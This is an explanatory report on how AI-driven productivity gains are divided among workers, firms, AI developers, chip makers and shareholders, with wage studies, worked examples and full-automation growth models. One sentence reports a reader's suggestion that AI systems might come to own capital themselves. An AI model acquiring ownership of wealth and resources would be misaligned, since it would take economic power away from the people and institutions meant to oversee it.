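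When firms adjust to AI by hiring fewer people, the average wage doesn't reflect most of the lost pay. Suppose insurers would have employed 100 young clerks at $50,000 each but employ 81 instead. The average young clerk still earns $50,000, but insurers pay young clerks $950,000 a year less in total. Some of the 19 who weren't hired will have found other jobs, so their combined loss is smaller than that.

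AI may not have caused all of this. Exposed jobs usually require a degree, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18% to 9%. The gap is also smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2% in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, compared with 13% in the payroll records.

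Young people's share of jobs also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces encouraging chatbots did not reduce their share of young staff more than other workplaces did. They calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in that share. AI could still have contributed more than this, because a firm that expects to need fewer juniors may stop hiring them before it starts using the tools.

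### Why the results differ

The studies measure different things, and most of their results can be true at the same time.

| Study | Who is compared | Pay data end | Difference in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users and non-users in the same occupation | December 2024 | None above 2% |
| Chequer and colleagues | Exposed workers and their colleagues at US firms using AI | 2023 | +2% to 3% on average, −5.5% to −7% at shrinking firms |
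| Johnston and Makridis | More and less exposed industries across US states | 2024 | About +0.9% per worker |
| Baslandze and colleagues | US firms with AI and what executives think would have happened without it | Late 2025 | About zero |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | More and less exposed US occupations | June 2026 | Little difference in base pay |
| Azar and colleagues | More and less exposed US office occupations | 2025 | −4.9% |

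Comparing AI users with non-users in the same occupation would not reveal a fall in pay across the whole occupation, which could explain why the results for Danish users and American office occupations seem to conflict. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept" and looked for signs of it. The 11 occupations they studied received about 20% of all Danish earnings both before and after ChatGPT's release. If pay in those occupations had fallen by 6.7% relative to other work, which was the American gap in 2024, their share would have dropped to about 18.9%. That drop should have been visible, so Danish office workers probably had not had a decline like the American one by the end of 2024.

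Makridis and Johnston think Danish wage-setting explains why Humlum and Vestergaard found so little effect on pay. Collective agreements cover about 82% of Danish workers, compared with about 12% of workers in the United States. These agreements limit how far employers can lower pay for a whole occupation, and they can also hold back individual raises. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that most of the workers they studied negotiate with their employer every year. They found no effect among software developers and marketing staff, whose pay is flexible, or among teachers, whose pay is set centrally. But in the 2025 version, the estimates for single occupations could generally rule out only changes above 6%. The study could have missed a 3% gain for developers, so the role of bargaining is still unclear.

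The studies' dates also matter, because three of the six have no pay data after 2024 and AI improved quickly during the period they cover. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the best systems went from solving 4.4% of the problems on a software engineering test in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. But later data don't always show larger effects on pay. The gap that Azar and colleagues found in official wage data was smaller in 2025 than in 2024, while the employment gap for young workers kept growing.

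For people who keep their jobs, the estimates of raises that can be expressed as elasticities are fairly close. They are 0.03 to 0.07 in the 2025 Danish version and 0.15 to 0.29 in the American industries, and the executives' answers are consistent with anything from zero to about 0.5. These ranges overlap with the 0.05 to 0.20 that economists found for older sources of productivity growth. So far, productivity gains from AI have not raised these workers' pay noticeably more or less than similar gains from new machines or export orders did. The evidence is more worrying about people whom firms did not hire and about the going rate for office work, where the American studies still disagree.

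## Which firms and owners collect the part that workers do not?

At an ordinary firm, perhaps 5 to 10 cents of each extra dollar that AI brings in goes to raises. The firm may not keep all of the rest as profit, because the company that sells the AI model charges a fee, and much of that fee goes to the businesses that make the chips and run the data centers. If the firm has strong rivals, it also has to cut its prices, which passes gains to its customers.

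### One saved dollar in three insurance markets

If an AI tool saves an insurer a dollar's worth of clerks' time on every policy and the AI supplier charges 20 cents per policy, the insurer's cost falls by 80 cents per policy. How much of that saving reaches customers depends on how many insurers compete and whether they all have the tool.

A standard model gives a rough answer. It assumes that n insurers have the same costs, that each decides how many policies to sell given what its rivals sell, and that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. The price is then:

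price = (A + n × c) / (n + 1)

Here c is the cost of a policy and A is the price at which nobody would buy one. If c falls by 80 cents for every insurer, the price falls by n/(n + 1) of that amount. The table shows the result in cents per policy, leaving out raises for the remaining clerks and the profit on any extra sales.

| Who collects | Many insurers | Four insurers | One insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
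| Customers | 80 | 64 | 40 |
| Insurers' owners | 0 | 16 | 40 |
| AI supplier and its suppliers | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The first insurer to adopt does much better than this. If only one of the four has the tool, the price falls by 16 cents, so that insurer's owners keep 64 cents per policy. Its rivals have to match the lower price without the saving and lose 16 cents on each policy they sell. Once they buy the same tool, the first insurer's gain shrinks to 16 cents. How long it keeps the 64 cents depends on how hard the tool is to copy. Rivals can buy the same chatbot subscription within a week, but they might need years to match a system trained on 20 years of the insurer's own claims.

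The right-hand column depends on the straight-line assumption. If a lone insurer always charged 25% more than its costs, it would cut its price by a full dollar when its cost fell by 80 cents. Concentration therefore gives owners the chance to keep the saving but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Some customers are businesses, which pass on only part of the saving to their own customers. If a trucking company saves 64 cents on a policy and has three rivals of equal size, its customers get about 51 cents and its owners keep the other 13. When a saving passes through several concentrated industries, owners keep a little at each stage before it reaches a household.

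### Large firms that invested in AI got larger

The best evidence on firms that use AI comes from the decade before chatbots. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used résumés and job postings to measure the number of AI specialists at publicly traded American companies. Companies whose AI investment grew by one standard deviation more between 2010 and 2018 had 19.5% higher sales, 18.1% more employees and a 22.3% higher market value.

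Companies that invested in AI had not been growing faster beforehand, and their extra growth appeared only two or three years after the investment. This makes it less likely that they hired AI specialists because they were already growing fast. Babina and colleagues also found that companies grew faster if they had long recruited from universities with strong AI research, which made it easier for them to hire AI graduates later.

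Sales and employment rose almost equally, so sales per worker barely changed. The companies grew by launching new products and showed no sign of having cut costs. Their owners gained because the companies were bigger, and employees gained mostly through new jobs.

The growth was much stronger among companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. Babina and colleagues think large firms benefit more because they have more data to train AI on. If AI pushes sales toward a few superstar firms, more industries will resemble those in the right-hand columns of the table.

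Fruits and Stout (2026) expect the opposite among firms that use AI. Their paper, *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, is a review for a law and economics think tank that argues against new competition rules. They cite research by Cai and colleagues showing that more first-time founders started businesses after ChatGPT's release, with smaller teams. A founder who can use AI for the bookkeeping and the website needs less money to start.

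Both findings can be true, since thousands of tiny new firms can coexist with a few giants that take most of the sales. But AI has changed in a way that favors Fruits and Stout's finding. An insurer that wanted AI in 2015 had to hire scarce specialists, while today it can rent a better system by the month. Large adopters probably have a smaller advantage now than Babina and colleagues found, unless it comes from private data that rented systems don't include.

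### What the AI developers earn

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published its accounts in October 2026 when it filed to sell shares. Its revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, about two and a half times the $4.7 billion of the quarter before, and it made its first operating profit (Williams 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). In the third quarter, revenue reached $17 billion, but costs jumped and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

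A developer can make a lot on each customer and still lose money. *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic has an 80% margin before the cost of training its models. At that margin, 16 of the insurer's 20 cents would be left before training. The company spends those 16 cents, and sometimes more, on developing its next model, because customers would switch to a rival's better model if it stopped.

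Much of the spending goes to other companies. Anthropic has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of computing from Amazon, Google, Broadcom and others. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) attaches a "$441 billion asterisk" to Anthropic's finances because of such commitments. That is about six and a half years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Williams concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for the commitments. The owners could become extremely rich if it does, but otherwise their money will have paid for other companies' data centers.

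Competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limits what a developer can charge. Suppose an open-weight model costs the insurer 3 cents per policy to run and saves 90 cents of clerks' time, while the developer's better model saves a dollar. The insurer will pay at most 13 cents for the better model, because it avoids spending 3 cents on the open-weight model and saves an extra 10 cents of clerks' time. A developer charging 20 cents would have to cut its fee by 7 cents, and in a market with many insurers those 7 cents would go to customers.

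Competitive pressure on AI developers is real but hard to measure. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* cites Stanford research showing that the gap between leading closed and open-weight models narrowed substantially on several tests in 2024, and notes that models have become cheaper to run. It adds that even a free model needs advanced chips and usually a large cloud company's computers. Cloud companies can reserve scarce chips for themselves, give credits to favored developers and build their own models into software that customers already use. Some are a developer's supplier, investor and competitor, so they can make money whichever model succeeds. Their AI profits are hard to isolate because the same data centers also run ordinary cloud services.

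### What the chip makers earn

So far, the clearest profits are in chips. NVIDIA, which designs most of the processors that run AI, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Each dollar of that revenue divided roughly like this:

| Where the dollar went | Cents |
|---|---|
| Making the products, including parts bought from other firms | 25 |
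| Research, sales and administration | 8 |
| Operating profit | 67 |

Research, sales and administration cost $9.2 billion, and operating profit was $77.5 billion. Even if every dollar of the $9.2 billion had gone to staff, they would have received about 11% of the two amounts combined. The labor share at the insurance office is 60%, so a dollar that moves from the office's value added to NVIDIA's mostly stops being pay. (This leaves out production staff, whose pay is in the first row, but outside manufacturers do most of that work.)

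The chip maker collects this profit because chips are scarce. When developers want more chips than the industry can make, the price rises until some of them drop out, and the chip maker keeps the difference between that price and its costs. Competition among developers doesn't help customers during the shortage, because every developer pays the same high price for computing. The profit should shrink as factories expand and rivals design alternatives, which would benefit buyers of AI.

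### How much innovators have kept in the past

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators after the Second World War kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Who Gains from Innovation?* Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products. Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on the money invested, so innovators' total share was larger than 2.2%.

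The estimate has two parts. An innovator at first captures about 7% of the benefit, and then loses about 20% of that advantage every year as others copy the idea. Over the innovation's whole life, the innovator's share is:

lifetime share = initial share × d / (d + yearly loss)

Here d is the rate at which later benefits count for less than current ones, after allowing for growth. A value of about 9% reproduces Nordhaus's 2.2%. The formula shows how much the answer would change if AI were harder to copy or suppliers could charge more at the start:

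| Initial share | Advantage lost each year | Lifetime share |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 7% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 20% | 9.3% |
| 30% | 5% | 19% |

NVIDIA's profits are too large to fit the top row. At the latest quarter's rate, its operating profit is $310 billion a year. If that were 7% of the benefit of AI, the benefit would already be $4.4 trillion a year. One of the more optimistic forecasts that Fruits and Stout cite, from 2023, was that AI would add about $7 trillion to annual world output after ten years.

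Either chip makers keep far more of the gains than innovators usually do, or their customers are paying now for benefits they expect later. The second is probably much of the explanation. Anthropic's computing commitments are several times its current revenue, so some of NVIDIA's profit comes from investors betting on AI rather than from savings that insurance offices have already made.

Nordhaus made a similar point about the internet boom. Shares in computing and internet companies gained about $6 trillion in value between 1995 and 2000. In Nordhaus's example, that gain would have been reasonable if productivity had grown much faster and the companies could have kept 90% of the benefit, about 40 times the historical share.

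Telephone companies also overbuilt in those years. Listed American ones raised their investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing failed, and later internet companies and their users benefited from the cables. AI investors could likewise lose money while customers get cheap computing. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a failed developer would leave less behind than a failed cable company did.

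The 2.2% is an average over decades and thousands of innovations, so it doesn't describe a particular company in a particular year. It is still the best reason to expect that, in the long run, customers will collect most of the value AI suppliers create. It applies less well if a few developers pull far ahead or chips stay scarce.

### Lower prices as a raise

A price cut reaches people who don't work and workers whose employers have never used AI. Suppose a clerk's household spends $60,000 a year, and AI lowers the price of a fifth of what it buys by 5%. The household saves $600 a year, or 1% of its spending, about as much as a 0.7% raise on a $90,000 salary would bring in before tax. It gains the same 1% if prices overall rise 2% in a year when they would have risen 3% without AI, though few people would notice or give AI the credit.

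When competition cuts firms' profits, lower prices are the main way that money can reach ordinary families, because spending is divided much more evenly than share ownership. But families gain only to the extent that they buy what AI makes cheaper. Rent and groceries take up much of a typical budget, and faster paperwork lowers their cost only a little.

Lower prices also come partly from lower pay for some workers. Hui, Reshef and Zhou, whose research the *Transformation* review describes, found that freelancers in work exposed to text and image generators lost jobs and earnings after those tools came out. Cheaper services do little to make up for the freelancers' losses. Freelance markets are easy to enter and have many sellers, so clients presumably kept most of the saving.

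### Who owns the shares

American companies have kept some of their gains as profit instead of passing them all on to customers. Corporate profits rose from 7.2% of gross domestic income in 1980 to 11.7% by late 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). Most of that rise came before AI could have caused it, but it shows that competition has not kept profits at their old level.

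A small part of the population receives most of those profits. In 2025, the richest 1% of American households owned about half of the shares and mutual funds held by households, according to the Federal Reserve's accounts of household wealth. The next 9% owned well over a third, and the poorer half owned about 1%.

NVIDIA returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in its latest quarter through dividends and share buybacks. If American households owned the whole company in the proportions above, that would be worth about $10,000 to each household in the richest 1% and about $4 to each in the poorer half.

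Retirement plans spread the gains somewhat further than direct stock ownership does, and the Federal Reserve counts the shares inside employers' plans separately. How much a worker gains depends on the type of plan. A clerk with a 401(k) gets richer if the AI shares in the account double. A teacher's traditional pension is based on salary and years of service, so the teacher's check stays the same when the pension fund's shares double. The school district can then pay less into the fund, and the gain goes to taxpayers.

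Foreign ownership makes the split harder to follow. Some of the profits of American AI companies go to investors abroad, and some American retirement accounts hold shares in foreign chip makers. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, builds this into a model of automation. In it, the return that households earn on their savings is:

R = r + θ × (automation rents ÷ capital)

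Here r is the ordinary return on capital and θ (unrelated to the earlier θs) is the share of automation rents that domestic households own. Suppose r is 5% and the rents equal 2% of all capital. If domestic households own all the rents, they earn 7% on their capital, and a household with $30,000 in savings receives $600 a year from the rents. If foreigners own two-fifths of the rents, the return falls to 6.2% and the household receives $360. A 0.7% cut to a $90,000 salary would cancel even the $600. With full domestic ownership, a household with $3 million would receive $60,000 a year from the rents.

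Bayraktar compares two model economies. In one, ownership is concentrated, automation hits low-skilled workers hard and older equipment quickly becomes obsolete. Automation lowers households' total consumption below what it would have been without it. In the other, ownership is broader, the productivity gains are larger and consumption rises. A rough comparison with American data puts the United States near the boundary between the two. Bayraktar chose many of the numbers to illustrate the two cases and changed several at once, so the model doesn't show how much broader ownership would achieve on its own.

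### Workers who collect some of the profit

Some workers, including many engineers at AI companies, are paid partly in shares. Suppose an engineer receives $200,000 in salary and $200,000 in shares, and the shares triple in value. The engineer gains another $400,000, but official statistics count only the original $400,000 as pay. The labor share therefore understates what these workers, most of whom were already well paid, gain from the AI boom.

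In South Korea, unions have won a share of AI profits for factory workers as well. In 2025, SK hynix, which makes the memory chips that AI processors depend on, agreed to put 10% of its operating profit into staff bonuses. It expects a profit of 250 trillion won (about $180 billion) in 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*). That would give each of its roughly 35,000 employees about 700 million won, or $512,000.

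SK hynix workers get ten cents of each extra dollar of operating profit, which is similar to what workers at ordinary firms get from a dollar of value added. Their bonuses are huge because the company expects to make about $5 million of profit per employee.

Workers at its rival Samsung Electronics saw those payouts and joined their union. Membership rose from about 6,300 in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). The union threatened an 18-day strike. At its first-quarter rate, the chip division would make nearly 11 trillion won ($7 billion) of profit in that time, so management had good reason to settle.

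Samsung's May 2026 agreement sets aside 10.5% of its chip division's operating profit for employee bonuses (Quartz, 2026). About 78,000 employees can each receive roughly $370,000 this year, and the scheme runs for ten years (Sobhan, 2026, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*). Samsung pays the bonus entirely in its own shares, and staff must hold two-thirds of them for one or two years (권 and 박, 2026, *메모리 빅2 성과급 주식으로…삼성전자 DS 100%·하이닉스 60%*).

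Samsung's chip workers can receive up to 600 million won each, while the 51,700 people in its device division, which makes phones and appliances, can receive about 6 million won ($4,000) each, according to *Feud deepens between Samsung's device, chip divisions over incentives* (Nam, 2026). One of the unions argues that profits from phones and appliances paid for the chip division's earlier investment. But the chip division made 53.7 trillion of the company's 57.2 trillion won in operating profit in the first quarter, and the chip workers' union now wants to bargain separately.

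SK hynix promised to pay the bonuses in cash for ten years, but a year later it asked staff to take most of the money in shares. Production workers rejected a plan to pay 60% in shares and then approved an even split between cash and shares, with 57% in favor, as Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*. The bonus scheme is due to last until 2034. Workers also agreed to let the company defer up to 3% of their wages in a year when it makes a loss. Some shareholders are suing the chief executive, arguing that the company shouldn't pay bonuses tied to operating profit without their approval.

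## What would the split be if AI could do nearly all work?

Samsung's management settled because its chip lines can't run for long without workers. Most of the evidence on pay comes from firms like Samsung, whose staff are costly to replace and could work elsewhere. If AI could do the whole job, replacing them would cost whatever the AI costs, and their next-best employer would be using the same AI. An elasticity of 0.1 from Danish or Portuguese firms would then be a poor guide. The link between pay and productivity across whole economies may not hold either, because it comes from a period when machines needed people to run them.

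### The wage ceiling

No employer will pay a person more for a task than it pays for an AI that does the task equally well. A worker who can do several tasks can move to the one that is hardest for AI, so that worker's pay can't exceed the price of having AI do that task.

Suppose an insurance clerk earns $45 an hour, or $90,000 a year, and can either process forms or handle difficult phone calls. The calls take ten times as much computing as the forms, and the price of computing halves every year. The table shows what AI charges for the work a clerk does in an hour:

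| Year | Forms | Difficult calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 | $600 |
| 1 | $30 | $300 |
| 2 | $15 | $150 |
| 3 | $7.50 | $75 |
| 4 | $3.75 | $37.50 |
| 5 | $1.88 | $18.75 |

In year 1, AI becomes cheaper than the clerk at processing forms, so the clerk moves to phone calls. The ceiling on the clerk's wage is now $300 an hour, but the clerk earns far less because other clerks are moving to the phones too. In year 4 the ceiling drops below $45 an hour, and the clerk can earn at most $75,000 a year. A year later, the clerk can earn at most $37,500.

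The ceiling on a clerk's wage depends on the price firms pay for AI, not on what it costs to run. If chips are scarce and their makers charge several times the production cost, firms pay more for AI and the ceiling is higher.

### Why pay could rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model pay as AI advances toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity, and AI takes over more complex ones each year. Output needs all the tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another (the elasticity of substitution is 0.5).

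At the start of the simulations, machines do 61% of tasks. Each worker has 4.6 units of capital, where one unit does as much of an automated task as one worker would. That comes to 7.6 units of capital per automated task and 2.6 units of labor per remaining task, so labor is scarce and well paid. As AI takes over more tasks, capital spreads more thinly and workers concentrate on the tasks that are left. The amounts per task are equal when AI does 82% of tasks, and from then on a worker is worth as much as a unit of capital.

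Up to that point, pay is given by:

pay = floor × (1 − Φ)² ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]²

Here Φ (phi, unrelated to the earlier φ) is the share of tasks that machines do, K is capital per worker, and the floor is what a worker would produce with no machines at all. Applied to the $90,000 clerk, the formula gives:

| Tasks machines do | Pay with today's capital | Labor share | Pay with twice the capital | Labor share |
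|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | $90,000 | 66% | $131,000 | 79% |
| 70% | $75,000 | 46% | $141,000 | 63% |
| 80% | $40,000 | 22% | $107,000 | 37% |
| 90% | $32,000 | 18% | $33,000 | 10% |
| 100% | $32,000 | 18% | $32,000 | 10% |

Doubling the capital protects the clerk's pay until machines do more than 80% of tasks, but it helps very little after that. Pay could therefore rise for years and still be close to a collapse.

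Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What AI takes over | What happens to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, forever | Rises roughly in line with output, which grows 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Every task | Rises slightly, then collapses before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Every task | Collapses after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | Collapses, then starts to recover around year 9 |

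When some tasks always remain, pay depends on a race between automation and investment. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, capital can grow by at most 18% a year in the long run. If AI takes over less than 9% of the remaining tasks each year, faster automation means faster wage growth. Between 9% and 18%, wages still rise but output rises faster, so the labor share tends to zero. Above 18%, wages collapse. (Their formal statement says that the labor share tends to one in the middle case, but their own growth rates imply zero.)

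### Pay at the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that computing can eventually do all valuable work and that the supply of it keeps growing without limit. Wages then settle at:

real wage = A × computing needed to replace the worker

A is the extra output that a unit of computing produces when the economy uses it elsewhere. If A is $10 an hour and replacing a phone clerk takes three units, the clerk earns $30 an hour. If computing grows a thousandfold, output grows about a thousandfold, but the clerk still earns $30 an hour. Labor's share of output therefore approaches zero even though pay doesn't fall.

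If better software halves the computing needed for every task, replacing the clerk takes half as much computing, but each unit of computing produces twice as much, so the clerk's real wage doesn't change. The wage falls only if AI's efficiency improves faster at the clerk's work than at other work.

Restrepo's figures also give a rough idea of how far away this is. The labor share can be no larger than human brains' share of total computing power. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and all the world's computers at about 10^21. If a brain performs 10^17, eight billion people have about 800,000 times as much computing power as the world's computers. Computers' total power would have to double about 20 times to catch up, at which point labor could receive at most half of income. Seven more doublings would bring the limit below 1%. If AI needed only a hundredth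 of the computing a brain uses for the same work, labor's share would reach these limits about seven doublings sooner.

So AGI that arrived while computing was still scarce would not immediately wipe out the labor share.

### Would inequality keep growing?

The labor share falls in most models of full automation. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find this result robust across the research they review. Ray and Mookherjee (2020), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, trace it to a single condition, that robots can produce robots. Investors can then keep adding machines, while the labor each worker can supply remains limited.

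In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they think this was wrong about the past. When machines need workers, extra capital lowers the return on capital and raises wages, so the savings of the rich partly benefit everyone else. Trammell and Patel argue that this would no longer happen once machines could work alone, and the gap between rich and poor would stop correcting itself.

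If two families start with equal wealth, earn 20% a year on it and have no other income, the one that saves more will pull far ahead. If one saves 90% of its income and the other 60%, their fortunes grow at 18% and 12% a year, and the first is nearly 14 times richer after 50 years. In today's economy, that much saving across the country would push the 20% return down.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. After full automation, they think the income figure could reach about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate. The highest recorded in any country so far is 0.63. Owning a home would help little, because an ordinary house plays no part in making robots or computers. Small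 savers would also miss some of the best investments, because most people can't buy into private companies, which held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a labor share near zero requires capital to keep growing forever. People will keep investing only if the return covers their machines' loss in value and the reward they want for waiting. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value each year as better models come out, so with 3% for waiting, a new machine would have to earn at least 33% a year. If the return drops below that, investment slows until the capital stock stops growing. Albrecht thinks the capital share might then settle at 50% to 70%.

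A 33% return looks easier to reach if machines can build machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a forum post, uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, even with current production methods. Such an economy would easily earn more than Albrecht's 33% at first. It is much less clear whether it could do so forever, since land, minerals and energy would eventually limit its growth.

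Albrecht's objection therefore seems right about the limiting case but less important for the next few decades. A capital share of 70% would leave workers with 30% of income, about half their share in the 1990s, and most families own very little capital.

A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay suggests that AI systems might end up owning the capital themselves, because they would know more about new investments than any human investor. The heirs of today's rich would then lose out along with everyone else.

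### What could keep labor's share up

**Tasks that AI can't do.** In Jones and Tonetti's growth model, output stays limited by its "weak links", the tasks people still do after machines have taken over most of the others. Growth speeds up only slowly, and labor stays scarce. This result requires some essential tasks to be impossible for AI, not just expensive. Restrepo explains that when an essential task holds back a growing economy, its price rises until automating it is profitable, however much computing it takes. In the long run, people are left with work the economy can grow without, such as crafts or hospitality, and their pay is still subject to the ceiling.

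**Demand for human service.** People may want a human singer or nurse even if a machine is just as good. Trammell gives this argument a precise form in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a person's satisfaction is:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human service. Machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people can, but each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before. With L fixed at 1 and prices in proportion to the satisfaction from one more unit, labor's share of spending is:

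| Machine-made goods per person | Labor's share of spending |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 8 | 93% |

Machine-made goods could become so cheap that people spend almost all their money on work done by other people. This outcome depends on people running out of new machine-made things to want, and Trammell doubts that they will. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, because other companies kept inventing new sodas. Similarly, someone in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses and cheese and spend the rest of their money on singers, without foreseeing that people would invent cars and phones.

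Time is another limit, because people who spend an evening watching a human performer can't spend it on something a machine might do better. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of the country's output. Trammell finds it hard to imagine that people will ever pay less to watch humans play football than to watch robots. But if a few stars earn most of that money, a high labor share wouldn't help the typical worker much.

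**Scarce land, energy or computing.** Scarcity helps workers only if AI depends on the scarce resource more than human labor does. A shortage of chips raises both the price of AI and the wage ceiling. A shortage of land or minerals slows investment without making labor scarce, and the income goes to the owners of the land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that earns 10% of income to their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarce. In the same scenario without the fixed resource, wages rise forever.

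If firms take years to adopt AI, investment has time to catch up. Restrepo compares two possible transitions. If computing is the bottleneck, AI takes over tasks gradually and total wages rise along the way. If AI's abilities are the bottleneck and computing is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Workers then take a sudden pay cut when their last remaining task is automated, while people in jobs AI can't yet do may earn a large premium for a time.

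Society can also reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. Korinek and Suh calculate what happens if a government holds back automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, the government would start doing this in year 14 and wages would keep rising, but the country would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had. Holding back automation protects workers only as long as governments and firms are willing to accept that loss.

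### Could people without capital still be better off?

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Without help from the government or their families, they would depend on what their wages could buy.

If the price of computing halves and that cuts the clerk's pay from $75,000 to $37,500, the clerk loses nothing as long as everything the clerk buys also halves in price. But if rent and groceries take 30% of the clerk's budget and don't get cheaper, the things that used to cost $75,000 now cost $48,750, and the clerk can afford 23% less.

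Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up worse off if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. They could move to a zone without AI, produce what they produced before and earn their old wages, so their total wages in the AI economy must be at least as high. The argument fails if workers need another resource that the AI economy uses, such as land.

This is also why Korinek and Suh's workers can lose so much. Before AGI, the clerk works with offices and machines that earn about 16% a year before depreciation. After AGI, capital can earn 50% a year in robot factories, so people in the AI-free zone couldn't afford the equipment they used to have. The clerk's $32,000 is what a person would produce without any equipment. Workers in Restrepo's starting economy have no such equipment to lose. Korinek and Suh's version seems the better guide for most office and factory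 workers.

If AI also speeds up science by doing research, each unit of computing and each worker could produce more every year, and wages could rise even while the labor share tends to zero. In Restrepo's version, if output grows 25% a year and 5 percentage points of that come from better technology, wages grow 5% a year, which would double the clerk's pay in about 14 years. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, concludes that economic theory alone can't settle whether pay would rise or fall.

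Countries that import their AI would have less income to replace people's lost wages. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like Britain whose AI belongs to foreign companies. The fees it pays abroad come to about an eighth of its output if they stay a constant share of the value of AI's work, and a quarter or more if that share rises with automation. Foreigners gradually acquire about 70% of the country's capital, or nearly all of it if the share keeps rising.

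### Signs that this economy is near

The wage ceiling gives the most direct test. If it starts to limit pay in an occupation, that pay should fall month by month with the price of AI, including for experienced workers. The 4.9% relative fall in the pay of exposed American office occupations doesn't fit this pattern, because the price of AI has fallen much faster.

The economy as a whole should change too. Output in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios eventually grows 18% a year, and returns on capital rise sharply, which should push up interest rates. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 such measures and grades how far each has moved beyond its past pattern. In July 2026 it found no decisive evidence of such a change:

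| Strength of evidence | Measures |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment; software relative to research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labor productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

Capital's share is a weak signal on its own, because it was rising long before AI and also responds to tariffs, inflation and market power. The supply-chain measures are more specific. They add up how much of each dollar spent on a product such as a computer goes to capital at every stage, from the mine to the factory. At 100%, machines would be making machines without any paid human work, a condition that nearly all models of a vanishing labor share require. In electronics, the industry that makes AI hardware,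 this measure was flat or falling slightly.

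## Does a smaller share of income mean less political power for workers?

Many people who write about AI expect workers to lose political power as their share of income falls. Their reasoning has three steps. A lower labor share sends more income to the people who own companies, so wealth becomes more concentrated. Rich people and large companies then use their money to influence the government. Finally, a government that can manage without its citizens' labor, taxes and cooperation has less reason to do what they want. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

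### How far a lower labor share concentrates wealth

The richest 1% of American households own nearly a third of the country's wealth. Suppose they receive 10% of all pay and 40% of all capital income. With a labor share of 60%, their share of total income is:

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%

If the labor share falls to 55%, the top 1%'s share of income rises to 23.5%. Wealth shifts more than income does, because the rich save a larger fraction of their income and earn a return on those savings. The table assumes that the top 1% have a savings rate about 1.7 times everyone else's, which reproduces their present share of wealth at a labor share of 60%. It also assumes that the return on their savings is 25% higher than average.

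| Labor share | Top 1%'s share of income at first | Top 1%'s share of wealth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 32% |
| 55% | 23.5% | 38% |
| 50% | 25% | 46% |
| 40% | 28% | 65% |

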